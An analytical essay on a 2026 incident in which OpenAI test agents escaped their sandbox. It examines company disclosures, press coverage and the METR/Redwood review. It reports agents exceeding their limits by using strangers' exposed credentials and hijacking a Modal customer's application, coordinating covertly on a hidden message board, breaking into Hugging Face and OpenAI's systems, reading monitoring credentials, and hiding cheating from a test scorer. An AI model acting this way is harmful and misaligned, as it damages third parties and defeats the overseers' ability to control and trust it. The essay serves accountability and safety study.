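OpenAI's update followed on Tuesday. Seetharaman, Satter and Cai then identified the provider as Modal in Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026), citing Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, and two unnamed people. OpenAI declined to discuss Modal's customer and referred the reporters to its update, so the update was out by the time they finished the story. Bubna confirmed the incident to Axios the same day and gave much the same account to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

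Politico covered the timeline and the Modal news together, under a headline saying that the models had also "staged a second attack". NEXTA's *OpenAI’s rogue models roamed the internet for 4 days* reproduces that headline. Harici's *OpenAI models exploit system vulnerabilities in rogue four-day cyberattack, triggering safety outcry*, apparently a retelling of the Politico story, reports that Bubna confirmed the Modal incident to Politico as well.

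The headline is misleading about the order of events. The agents took over the application on Modal on their way to Hugging Face, two days before they got in, so the takeover was an early step in one campaign. "Roamed" is also slightly inaccurate, since the agents spent more than half of those four days inside Hugging Face. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) makes a more serious timeline error. It reports that the agents had roamed the internet for over four days before the attack, but those four days include the attack.

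### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI wrote that it had been finding "a small number of cases" in which its models used publicly exposed credentials to get into accounts on other services. Four of these accounts, each on a different service, were part of the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one as "an outbound relay and staging path", sending traffic through it and preparing material there for the attack. They stored data in another. They only read the remaining two, and neither helped them compromise Hugging Face.

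Unlike the July 21 disclosure, this one showed that the agents had gone well beyond one company, and roughly what they had done with each account. OpenAI also volunteered that the models had used public web tools, such as sites for sharing text and taking screenshots, though it had found no compromise of those tools.

The count of four covers only services other than Hugging Face, so it leaves out the Hugging Face users whose accounts the agents entered. OpenAI did not publish a total for all the people and organisations whose accounts its agents had entered, but it is certainly higher than four.

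After the four accounts, OpenAI added in parentheses "and a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". It gave no number, date or service for these accounts, and did not explain what the agents had done with them. This was the first public sign from OpenAI that its agents had used strangers' credentials outside the Hugging Face incident, and it deserved its own bullet point. Most of the coverage ignored it. In August, OpenAI described agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but it is unclear whether the "few accounts" include those.

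The update didn't describe what was in the two accounts that the agents only read. That access may have been harmless, but if an account holds private files or customer records, most of the damage comes from a stranger reading them.

"Data storage" also understated how the agents used their account at Organization 1. According to OpenAI's August report, they kept stolen credentials and attack code there, including material for attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had already found Hugging Face's credentials in the account on July 20, so it knew on July 28 that the account held more than ordinary data.

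OpenAI said it had found nothing else on the "level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in was very severe, so a lesser incident could still have been serious. OpenAI also said it had "not seen evidence of broader impact" on the four services. It could check its agents' records to see what they had attempted, but it would usually need the service owner's records too to learn what had happened inside a service. It wrote that it would "continue to notify service owners directly", which implies that it had started but may not have finished.

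### The model awaiting approval

In the first of the seven bullet points, OpenAI wrote that "no models planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. It explained that the "pre-release model" in its July 21 statement was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

OpenAI had a pressing reason to clear this up. Axios reported that it was seeking the US government's approval to release its most powerful model, and that Altman's Washington trip would include the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The Trump administration had become much stricter about new models over the summer. In June, according to Semafor, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next release to government-approved users. The administration had also introduced nominally voluntary reviews of new models. An official who had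 read about a "pre-release model" hacking another company could easily have assumed that it was the model OpenAI now wanted to release.

The correction was true as far as anyone has shown, but OpenAI worded it narrowly. It excluded GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on sale, and covered only the exploitation of Hugging Face. In August OpenAI disclosed that the unreleased model behind some of the July 19 activity in its own systems came from the same family as its next model, Astra, which was probably the one it was discussing in Washington. OpenAI stressed that the two models were distinct and had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That difference is meaningful, but a regulator deciding on a release would have wanted to know in July that a closely related model had taken administrator rights inside OpenAI.

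OpenAI's claim that the prototype had been "deactivated" may have been accurate, but the company had not yet shut down every version in the same family of models. It had shut down the known work on the family by July 23 and stopped training and running the prototype on July 25. On July 29, a day after the update, staff identified another version and shut it down.

On a podcast released that Tuesday, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". The same day, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a letter asking the government to support work on ways of doing that. Altman's meetings probably help explain why OpenAI's disclosure didn't mention other victims until its fifth bullet point, though it would be too cynical to treat all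 of this as preparation for them.

### Modal's position

Modal said one of its customers had left an application open to anyone. "Modal's platform or isolation were not compromised in any way," Bubna told Reuters.

Isolation matters because a cloud company runs many customers' programs on shared machines and has to keep each one separate from the rest. If the agents had broken that isolation, every other Modal customer would have had reason to worry, and Modal would have failed to provide something it sells. If they hadn't, the damage was limited to a customer that had already left its system open to anyone on the internet.

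Modal obviously had an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's August report backs it up. OpenAI had the agents' own records, and a successful escape from the customer's container, the sealed compartment in which the application ran, would probably have shown up in them. (OpenAI had an interest in a short list of victims too, so it isn't a neutral witness.)

The customer's mistake doesn't make the agents' conduct more acceptable. Bubna told Axios that the customer's code "had a vulnerability that was exploited", and the agents then used the container for days. They sent traffic through it, used exposed credentials from it to query other companies' services, and eventually connected it to Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face called the container the agents' "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". In July, OpenAI called it an "outbound relay and staging path", which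 is technically similar but makes it sound much less important.

Some reporters failed to distinguish Modal from its customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, attributed to Bubna roughly what he had denied, although the article's summary correctly refers to an account at Modal. Axios called Modal the second company that the agents had hacked, although its headline referred to a second account. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agent had "accessed its systems", which is defensible if "its" means that Modal owned the machines. Reuters's headline, which referred to a "customer at second tech firm", was the most accurate.

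The application on Modal's service was attacking another company from July 9 to July 13. Bubna left open when Modal noticed and who told it, and Reuters, Bloomberg and Axios didn't report either detail. Modal may have learned from OpenAI, from Hugging Face or from its own monitoring. The answer would show whether OpenAI's direct notifications were reaching people before journalists did.

### Counting the accounts

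An unnamed person told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services OpenAI had described. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the agents had opened an account on each with exposed credentials, because the application on Modal didn't require any. Either OpenAI described the cases imprecisely or Modal was a fifth service.

Loose wording is the better explanation. OpenAI's August report discussed the Modal case under a heading about third parties "whose publicly exposed credentials were used by agents", then explained that the application required no authentication. So OpenAI grouped Modal with the exposed credentials cases even when it knew that the label didn't fit. It also described the agents' use of the customer's container as an "outbound relay", the same phrase it had used in July for one of the four accounts.

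The numbers are also consistent with Modal being one of the four services. In July OpenAI wrote that two of the four accounts had not helped the agents against Hugging Face, which leaves two that had. The August section on third parties that the agents used "in furtherance of" the attack also describes two, Organization 1 and Modal's customer. If Modal were a fifth service, OpenAI would have dropped a service through which the agents had relayed their attack from its fullest account of the incident.

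| Use of the account, according to OpenAI in July | Likely service | Fit with the August report |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound relay and staging path | Modal | Good on use, poor on credentials |
| Data storage | Organization 1 | Good on both |
| Read only | Unidentified | No matching description |
| Read only | Unidentified | No matching description |

The word "staging" could refer to either Modal or the Organization 1 account, which OpenAI called a "storage and staging location" in August. If Organization 1 was the relay, the storage account would be on some other service and Modal would not be among the four. This seems less likely, because OpenAI's description of the Organization 1 account doesn't mention the agents sending traffic out through it.

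The agents used accounts or applications at Hugging Face and four other services. Modal is probably one of those four rather than an additional service. If so, Hugging Face and Modal are the only two of the five whose names are public. Organization 1, which stores software packages for its users, may be Docker Hub, a public library of software images. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents uploaded images to Docker Hub, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it is Organization 1. Nothing comparable is known about the other two services.

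### What OpenAI knew about Organization 1

The account at Organization 1 matters most of the four for judging OpenAI's candour, because OpenAI has given a date by which it knew about it. The account was one of the clues that connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI left it out of its first statement on July 21 and disclosed it only on July 28, without naming the organization.

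The July 28 wording makes the discovery sound more recent than it was. "We have been finding a small number of cases" suggests that a continuing review was still turning up results. That may well be true of the two read-only accounts, but OpenAI had known about the storage account for eight days.

Besides wanting to warn Organization 1 first, OpenAI had other legitimate reasons for leaving the account out on July 21. It may not yet have known whether the account belonged to a stranger or the agents had registered it themselves. Some of the files in it were publicly accessible, and OpenAI had only just begun to preserve and remove them, so drawing attention to the account could have helped other people find stolen credentials. OpenAI had also only just learned that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a much worse problem.

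The less charitable reading is that mentioning a second service would have weakened OpenAI's July 21 account, which described a narrow hunt for test answers with one victim and ended with thanks from that victim's chief executive. OpenAI had no similar quotation from the unnamed service where a customer account was misused. Mentioning that service would also have raised the question of how many more there were, in a week when OpenAI wanted the government's approval for a new model.

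The innocent reading is good enough for July 21, but it gets weaker with each day after that. The best evidence against it is the July 28 update, which disclosed all four accounts without identifying anyone. OpenAI could have protected Organization 1 in the same way on July 22 or 23. By then OpenAI's staff had presumably dealt with the public files as well. None of this amounts to evidence of a cover-up, and a week is not long for an investigation of this size. But if OpenAI had written on July 28 that it had known of one account since July 20, readers could have judged the delay for themselves.

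Hugging Face did not mention the same account or the outside sandbox in its July 16 notice. It had recovered logs from the sandbox while shutting the agents out, so it knew of the sandbox by about July 13. As the victim, Hugging Face had less of a duty to explain, though Modal's customer might have wanted to know sooner. OpenAI has not disclosed when it learned of the Modal application. It was comparing findings with Hugging Face from July 20, so it could have known within a day or two.

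### Whether the press forced the disclosure

Reuters was asking OpenAI about Modal on the day OpenAI disclosed the four accounts. Reuters had published its story about OpenAI's late discovery four days earlier, and AI executives had been calling for details all week. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported that Delangue had publicly asked for the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did and wrote. OpenAI may have come forward because reporters were about to expose it, but the timing alone doesn't show this.

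However, the update doesn't read like a reply to Reuters. Reuters had identified one affected service, while OpenAI disclosed four, along with the accounts in other tests, which nobody seems to have asked about. OpenAI also named the software flaw behind the escape and explained what had become of the prototype, but it did not mention Modal. If it had been answering a question about a Modal customer, it would probably have said something about customers who leave their applications open, since that was the most favourable fact available.

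Hugging Face's timeline is a more convincing trigger. OpenAI wrote in the update that it had contributed to the timeline, so it knew beforehand that Hugging Face would describe a third party's sandbox. Once the timeline was out, the July 21 account, which described a single victim, was plainly incomplete. This also put pressure on OpenAI, though from the victim, and OpenAI supplied the missing information within about a day.

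In August OpenAI gave a different reason for its updates, writing that "it is important to share learnings with the wider community". This may be sincere and still not explain the timing, since the same facts would have been just as useful to that community a few days earlier. The best evidence would be the times when Reuters first contacted OpenAI and when OpenAI finished its draft, but neither company has published them. Reuters may have sped up the update by a few hours, but it seems unlikely to have been the reason for it.

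The press did matter in making Modal's name public. Hugging Face had withheld it, and OpenAI declined to discuss Modal's customer even after Bubna had spoken on the record. Without Reuters, Modal's other customers might not have learned until OpenAI's August report that someone had used a badly secured application on the same service to attack another company. Once they knew, they could check their own applications for the same mistake. Customers of the unidentified services have had no such warning.

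### Who ran the application

By July 29, an unnamed source had told Axios that the application on Modal was connected to CyberGym and that the agent had reached the application while trying to complete its assigned test (*Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*). Axios took this as a sign that the agents were still pursuing their task after escaping, which fits what OpenAI and Hugging Face had already written about the agents' purpose. Modal declined to comment on the connection.

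Axios described the application as "infrastructure tied to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark", which probably led many readers to think that the university researchers behind both benchmarks had left their own server open. Jingxuan He, one of those researchers, told Bloomberg that several versions of CyberGym were in use and that he did not know who was responsible for this one. He added that whoever set it up had not done so securely.

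Hugging Face corrected its timeline on July 30 to clarify that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also said that an unknown third party had deployed the application and labelled it CyberGym, and that the opening the agents used does not exist in the CyberGym software that the researchers publish.

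In the same edit, Hugging Face softened its description of what the agents took. Axios had quoted the earlier version, in which the five datasets contained "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions". In the corrected text, which Schneier on Security reprinted, the datasets' names and files only "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks' challenges and solutions. The earlier version implied that the agents had found the answers they were looking for, which the corrected text leaves open.

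Hugging Face made and dated these changes within three days, but they did not spread as widely as the original. OpenAI's August report still refers to "a publicly accessible CyberGym application hosted on Modal", which is accurate but could lead readers to make the same mistake about who ran it. The real operator has not come forward. Modal presumably knows which customer it was, but nobody has said publicly whether that customer learned of the break-in from Modal, OpenAI or the news.

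## August: OpenAI's conference talk, its technical report and the outside review

At the end of July, the public account of the incident still began around July 9, when agents escaped from a sandbox. On August 5, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had taken over part of OpenAI's own systems before they reached Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that some of its staff had noticed parts of this at the time.

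### The Black Hat talk

OpenAI spoke at Black Hat, a conference for security specialists held in Las Vegas each summer. It had a forty-minute slot, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026). The speakers were Eric Wallace, a technical lead on OpenAI's alignment team, and Michael Dalton, who works on the security of the company's agents and infrastructure.

They traced the incident to May 7, when OpenAI began training an unreleased model. A day later, an agent received a task that depended on files from the internet, which it could not reach. While looking for a workaround, it found that it could save files on an internal service that supplies agents with software packages. A few days later, another agent was missing a file that staff had forgotten to upload, so it left a note on the service asking whether anyone had a copy. Other agents found the note, added their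 own, and began using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had got onto the internet.

According to a timeline Willison built from the video of the talk, OpenAI started training the "highly persistent" model on June 11, and that model later did most of the hacking. On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the package service, and on July 4 their activity overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed its work, believing it had solved the problem, Axios reported. The agents had a new message board within days.

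OpenAI gave the talk at the organisers' request and had not published any of this in writing. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that companies usually explain a security incident in a blog post or report. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote on social media that the case was so complex that the company wanted to share what had happened and what it had learned.

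Speaking at Black Hat was a reasonable way to reach the people who defend computer networks, and it gave the public the facts three weeks before the technical report did. But a talk makes a poor record, because the first reporters had to rely on what they heard in the room or on each other. Two of them disagreed, as noze noticed, about when the agents took over the package service. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) placed it between July 4 and July 6, while The Register gave June 26. OpenAI's report later accounted for both dates, since the takeover happened on June 26 and OpenAI discovered it on July 5.

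Reporters also struggled with the claim that agents had breached OpenAI before Hugging Face, because OpenAI was breached twice. The takeover of the package service came first. The much deeper intrusion into OpenAI's research systems peaked on July 19, almost a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI's report describes the attack on its research systems as separate activity that did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face, but Forlini wrote that the agents hacked OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently failed to find what they needed and then went to Hugging Face.

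Coverage of the talk left out the most damaging facts. Neither the news reports nor Willison's timeline mentions that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour before the July outage. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) even reported that the agents had traded information for months "unbeknownst to OpenAI employees". It isn't clear whether the speakers said this or the reporter inferred it. According to SC Media, OpenAI was still working through more than 7 billion log entries, so the speakers may not have known otherwise.

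### What OpenAI's staff had seen

On August 26, OpenAI listed several occasions when its staff had seen part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these occasions.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | OpenAI has not described any response. |
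| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| July 5 | After the outage, responders found that agents had administrator-level control of the package service. | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service. |

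Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. The earliest runs that the outside reviewers later examined began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet at 00:06, so the repair held for about three hours of testing.

The June 27 decision to let the test continue is the hardest of these to defend. By then, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, responders had identified the right test and knew that its agents were sending each other messages and moving through the network. They may have let it continue because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a false alarm once it is traced to the test. OpenAI hasn't offered this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the message board, which had nothing to do with the assigned tasks.

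It also makes the events of July 5 harder to understand. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered, but responders had connected an alert to it eight days earlier. Presumably the people who handled the June alert did not pass on what they had found, or mentioned it only as a minor detail.

After the Black Hat talk, Axios reported that OpenAI "cleared the message board", and Forlini reported that OpenAI had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down. In these accounts, OpenAI acted to stop the agents from cooperating, and the agents found a way back. OpenAI's blog post of August 26 instead describes the deletion of the messages as a "side effect" of rebuilding the service. In this account, OpenAI was fixing a software flaw and its incident leaders did not know that agents had been cooperating,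 so they had no particular reason to check whether the agents would start again.

The warning in May may have been the most valuable one to miss. It came about two weeks before OpenAI began training the persistent model. According to the technical report, the agents that set up the new message board on July 8 had trained during the period when the old one was available, along with unintended internet access. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. If somebody had closed off the package service at the end of May, the model would have had less chance to pick up the habit. (It might have picked it up anyway, since the first agents to leave notes had no earlier message board to learn from.)

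OpenAI conceded in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it wrote "should have", which comes close to admitting fault, whereas "could have" admits only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI may have chosen the milder word for the technical report because regulators were more likely to quote that document, or two people may have drafted the two sentences.

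OpenAI's statements on July 21 and July 28 left out both the earlier takeover and the agents' messages, although the company already knew about them. It had opened a security incident on July 5 because agents had taken over a service in its test environment, and had reported the flaw to the vendor the next day. Staff also knew about the message board by July 20, when they disabled 311 repositories that agents had been using for messages. On July 21, the company nevertheless described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment". The public first heard of the takeover and the messages on August 5.

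Many of OpenAI's other omissions in July are understandable because the investigation had only just begun. That is a weaker excuse for leaving out the agents' messages, since OpenAI already had a file on the July 5 incident and the discovery of the message board had led to a clean-up. Perhaps OpenAI wanted to understand the messages before describing them. But one sentence saying that the agents had been communicating would have given other developers reason to look for the same thing in their own tests, and it would have corrected the widespread impression that there was only one runaway agent.

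### The technical report as a disclosure

OpenAI had promised on July 24 to publish a technical report, so outside pressure did not prompt it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the incident two days before publication, too late to have influenced a 37-page report much, though the subpoena may have affected the release date.

In the report, OpenAI is unusually frank about damage to itself, which no outside victim could have made public. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. According to OpenAI's timeline, this happened more than two and a half hours after the alert and almost three hours before staff began stopping the runs, so OpenAI was already looking into the agents' activity when they took the secrets. The sequence is clear only because OpenAI published the times to the minute, which it had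 not done in July.

The main text starts the timeline with the agent that got stuck on May 8, but the table of events at the back dates the first file agents wrote to the package service to April 20. OpenAI doesn't explain what that file was. It may have been harmless, but the incident could have begun earlier than the talk suggested.

OpenAI's interpretation of the events is less convincing than its chronology. The company calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. None of these seems to have been very rare at OpenAI. In its own tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent. Several of its researchers told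 the outside reviewers that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The outcome was rare, but OpenAI's own evidence suggests that the conditions for it had been in place for weeks.

### What METR and Redwood Research were asked to do

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, beginning on July 29.

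The review's terms were narrow. Forlini and a summary by Greenblatt (2026) both give the period under review as July 7 to July 13. According to METR's full report, which is more exact, OpenAI formally set the period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the material it supplied dated from July 7 or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first message board, and only because they asked for it.

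The outside review covered seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and how they worked together. METR had proposed most of these in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI added one about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The terms left out several other questions from METR's post, including whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern and how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

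The outside review cannot confirm the missed warnings. The June 27 alert and the July 5 discovery fall within the review's formal dates, but it could not cover how OpenAI handled them, and the May sighting came before that period. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. There is little reason to doubt that the warnings happened, since they embarrass OpenAI, but nobody outside the company can judge whether the list is complete.

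OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they objected that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. To test how complete this material was, they took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

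The investigators could not run the internal-only research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR acknowledged that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but the conclusions about motive deserve more caution.

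OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admitted that it made some judgement calls in drafting to avoid discouraging AI developers from inviting investigators in future. Even so, the investigators don't seem to have been lenient. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" and warned that it might be the last.

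According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, neither of which it could do in this case.

### What they found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it before about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal-only research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

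Once the attack had started, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined it. A few coordinating agents handed out assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. Agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This helps explain how they did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have done.

METR also found that the attack was fading before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, and by early that morning the eleven most important coordinators were gone. METR suspects that something outside the agents' control shut them down but could not find out what, and OpenAI has not explained it.

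METR adds that when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, it contacted Modal so that Modal could remove them from a Modal customer's application. Modal therefore heard from Hugging Face, another victim, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, both companies believed the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to their test, though Hugging Face presented this only as an inference in the summary that Schneier on Security quoted.

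METR found that the agents didn't need the answers, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected to fail ExploitGym's second check, which tests whether an agent exploited the intended flaw. They hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked, so that they could make a flag obtained by cheating look legitimate. The agents also worked hard to conceal their cheating from the automatic scorer, although METR found only small-scale tampering in the records it reviewed.

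Since OpenAI's version of the test left out that check, any of these agents could have passed by simply handing in the flag.

METR hedged this finding, writing that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scoring. The agents did not all have the same goal. The one that first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials was seeking a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, which might have held several kinds of clues. Still, METR's explanation accounts for why hundreds of agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the flags, which the July version can't explain.

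OpenAI accepted the correction only in part. Its blog post explains that most agents already had the right flag, but the technical report, published the same day, still describes them as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. METR corrected the usual account of the agents' motive in a statement to Forlini, but people who read only the technical report, which is longer and more official than the blog post, will still get the old account.

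The correction matters because the July version made the models look more innocent. Fortune wrote in late July that the models may not have thought they were cheating. The transcripts show that many did. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical". According to METR, the instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw, and the agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. They joined in because they thought it would help the group. Since these agents had understood their instructions, clearer ones might not have prevented the attack.

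### July statements that August changed

Several of OpenAI's earlier statements needed refining after the talk and the two reports.

| What OpenAI wrote in July | What emerged in August |
|---|---|
| The tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". | Agents had first reached the internet from OpenAI's research environment by May 26. |
| The models used a previously unknown flaw to get online. | Agents had found and used several flaws in the same service since May. |
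| The models moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access. | Agents got online through the package service. The deepest intrusion into OpenAI's systems came on July 19 and was not a step towards Hugging Face. |
| The models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to ExploitGym. | They could already produce the flags and mainly wanted to learn about the scoring. |
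| OpenAI had "deactivated" the research prototype. | Staff found and shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family on July 29. |

Most of these are ordinary corrections to early findings. The first row is different, because OpenAI had known since July 5 that agents had taken control of part of that environment.

OpenAI did not label any of this as a correction. On August 26 it added a sentence to the top of its July 21 post inviting people to read its findings, but left the original text unchanged. The post has no note beside the claims that no longer hold, so someone who finds it through a search will still read that the agents were trying to get the solutions.

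### What stayed undisclosed

OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents and did not respond when Forlini asked about the omission. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that developers may change, so the wording would show whether OpenAI had encouraged the agents to go further than usual. METR's summary of the instructions suggests that it hadn't, but confirming this would require the exact wording.

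Organization 1 remained anonymous, as did the two services on which agents had only read an account. METR left some of the search terms that OpenAI had used to select transcripts out of its report, because they mentioned outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected with the incident. OpenAI and its reviewers therefore knew of other services that were relevant to the case in some way. That doesn't mean the agents broke into those services, and OpenAI may have been protecting account holders.

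Forlini also complained that OpenAI's report had no code and none of the agents' messages, unlike Hugging Face's account. She was nearly right about the technical report, which quotes a single note from May, but the blog post quotes about twenty messages and pieces of reasoning. Withholding working attack code seems right. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue had asked for a redacted set of the agents' records, but OpenAI gave the transcripts only to METR and Redwood.

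The gaps about people matter more for judging the missed warnings. OpenAI has not disclosed which team saw the message board in May, whom that team told, or why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue. It wrote that it was still reviewing "the process and operating practices" behind its response, so it may still disclose some of this.

### The promised changes to incident response

OpenAI's new rules respond fairly directly to the June 27 decision. Monitoring systems will now page researchers and security staff at any hour about the most serious alerts. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default that apparently applied in June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. In August, OpenAI was still building systems that can stop a test when nobody answers.

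OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Before the incident, that monitoring did not cover the tests in which the agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI is also adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which teams must take part, and who may stop a test or approve a restart. Under such rules, the May sighting should have reached the people who handled the July 5 incident, and someone who knew about the message board would have had to approve the July 7 restart. In August, OpenAI had still only promised much of this, and it gave no date for finishing it.

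The plan has very little about telling anyone outside the company. OpenAI includes "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate" in a list of decisions that need a clear owner, but sets no deadline for warning a victim and no rule for when to inform the authorities or the public.

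## Earlier and separate incidents reported in August and September

In its August report, OpenAI traced the agents' message board back to May, but the attack on Hugging Face still seemed to begin in July. On September 16, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May 13. By then, outside testers and researchers had reported several other incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI treats the May activity and these other incidents as separate from the July attack. The separation matters most for the May activity, because if it was part of the July attack, OpenAI's first statements left out the beginning of the attack.

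### Hugging Face in May

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found the May activity about a week before the Reuters story (reprinted in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). He found evidence that agents had hijacked two users' accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were mapping the company's network or testing it for ways in. They found no sign that the agents had succeeded.

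Reuters did not describe the records he used. Much of what users do on Hugging Face is public, which may explain how an outsider could still find traces four months later. Two other experts agreed that the agents were OpenAI's. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called it a "clear warning sign". Similar behaviour is weaker evidence than the server name that linked the July activity to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not dispute the attribution.

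OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had already disclosed the May 13 event in its August report and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. Hugging Face did not respond to Reuters.

Pusateri was partly right. According to OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run on May 13 needed a protein database file that it could not find. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face, searched the site, and used an access token that a user had left exposed to try to find the file. On May 26, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and a small web application on Hugging Face.

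| | OpenAI's August report | The researchers' findings in September |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 13 | As early as May 13 |
| Access | One user's exposed token | Two users' accounts |
| What agents did | Looked for a missing file | Sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers |
| Apparent purpose | Completing a training task | Finding weaknesses in the site |
| Result | Not described | No evidence of a breach |
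| Activity on May 26 | Six exposed tokens, a repository and an application | Not covered |

The date and the use of a stranger's credentials had therefore been public for three weeks, but the second account, the odd files and the probing were new. Both descriptions of the agents' purpose may be correct, since an agent that can't find a file might start testing the servers where it expects the file to be.

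OpenAI's reply also suggests that its August report was incomplete, because OpenAI would have had little to tell Hugging Face in September if the report had covered everything Wiedermann-Moeller found. But Reuters described the earlier disclosure as being about the theft of one user's credential and did not mention the six tokens of May 26, so Reuters readers would have underestimated how much OpenAI had already admitted.

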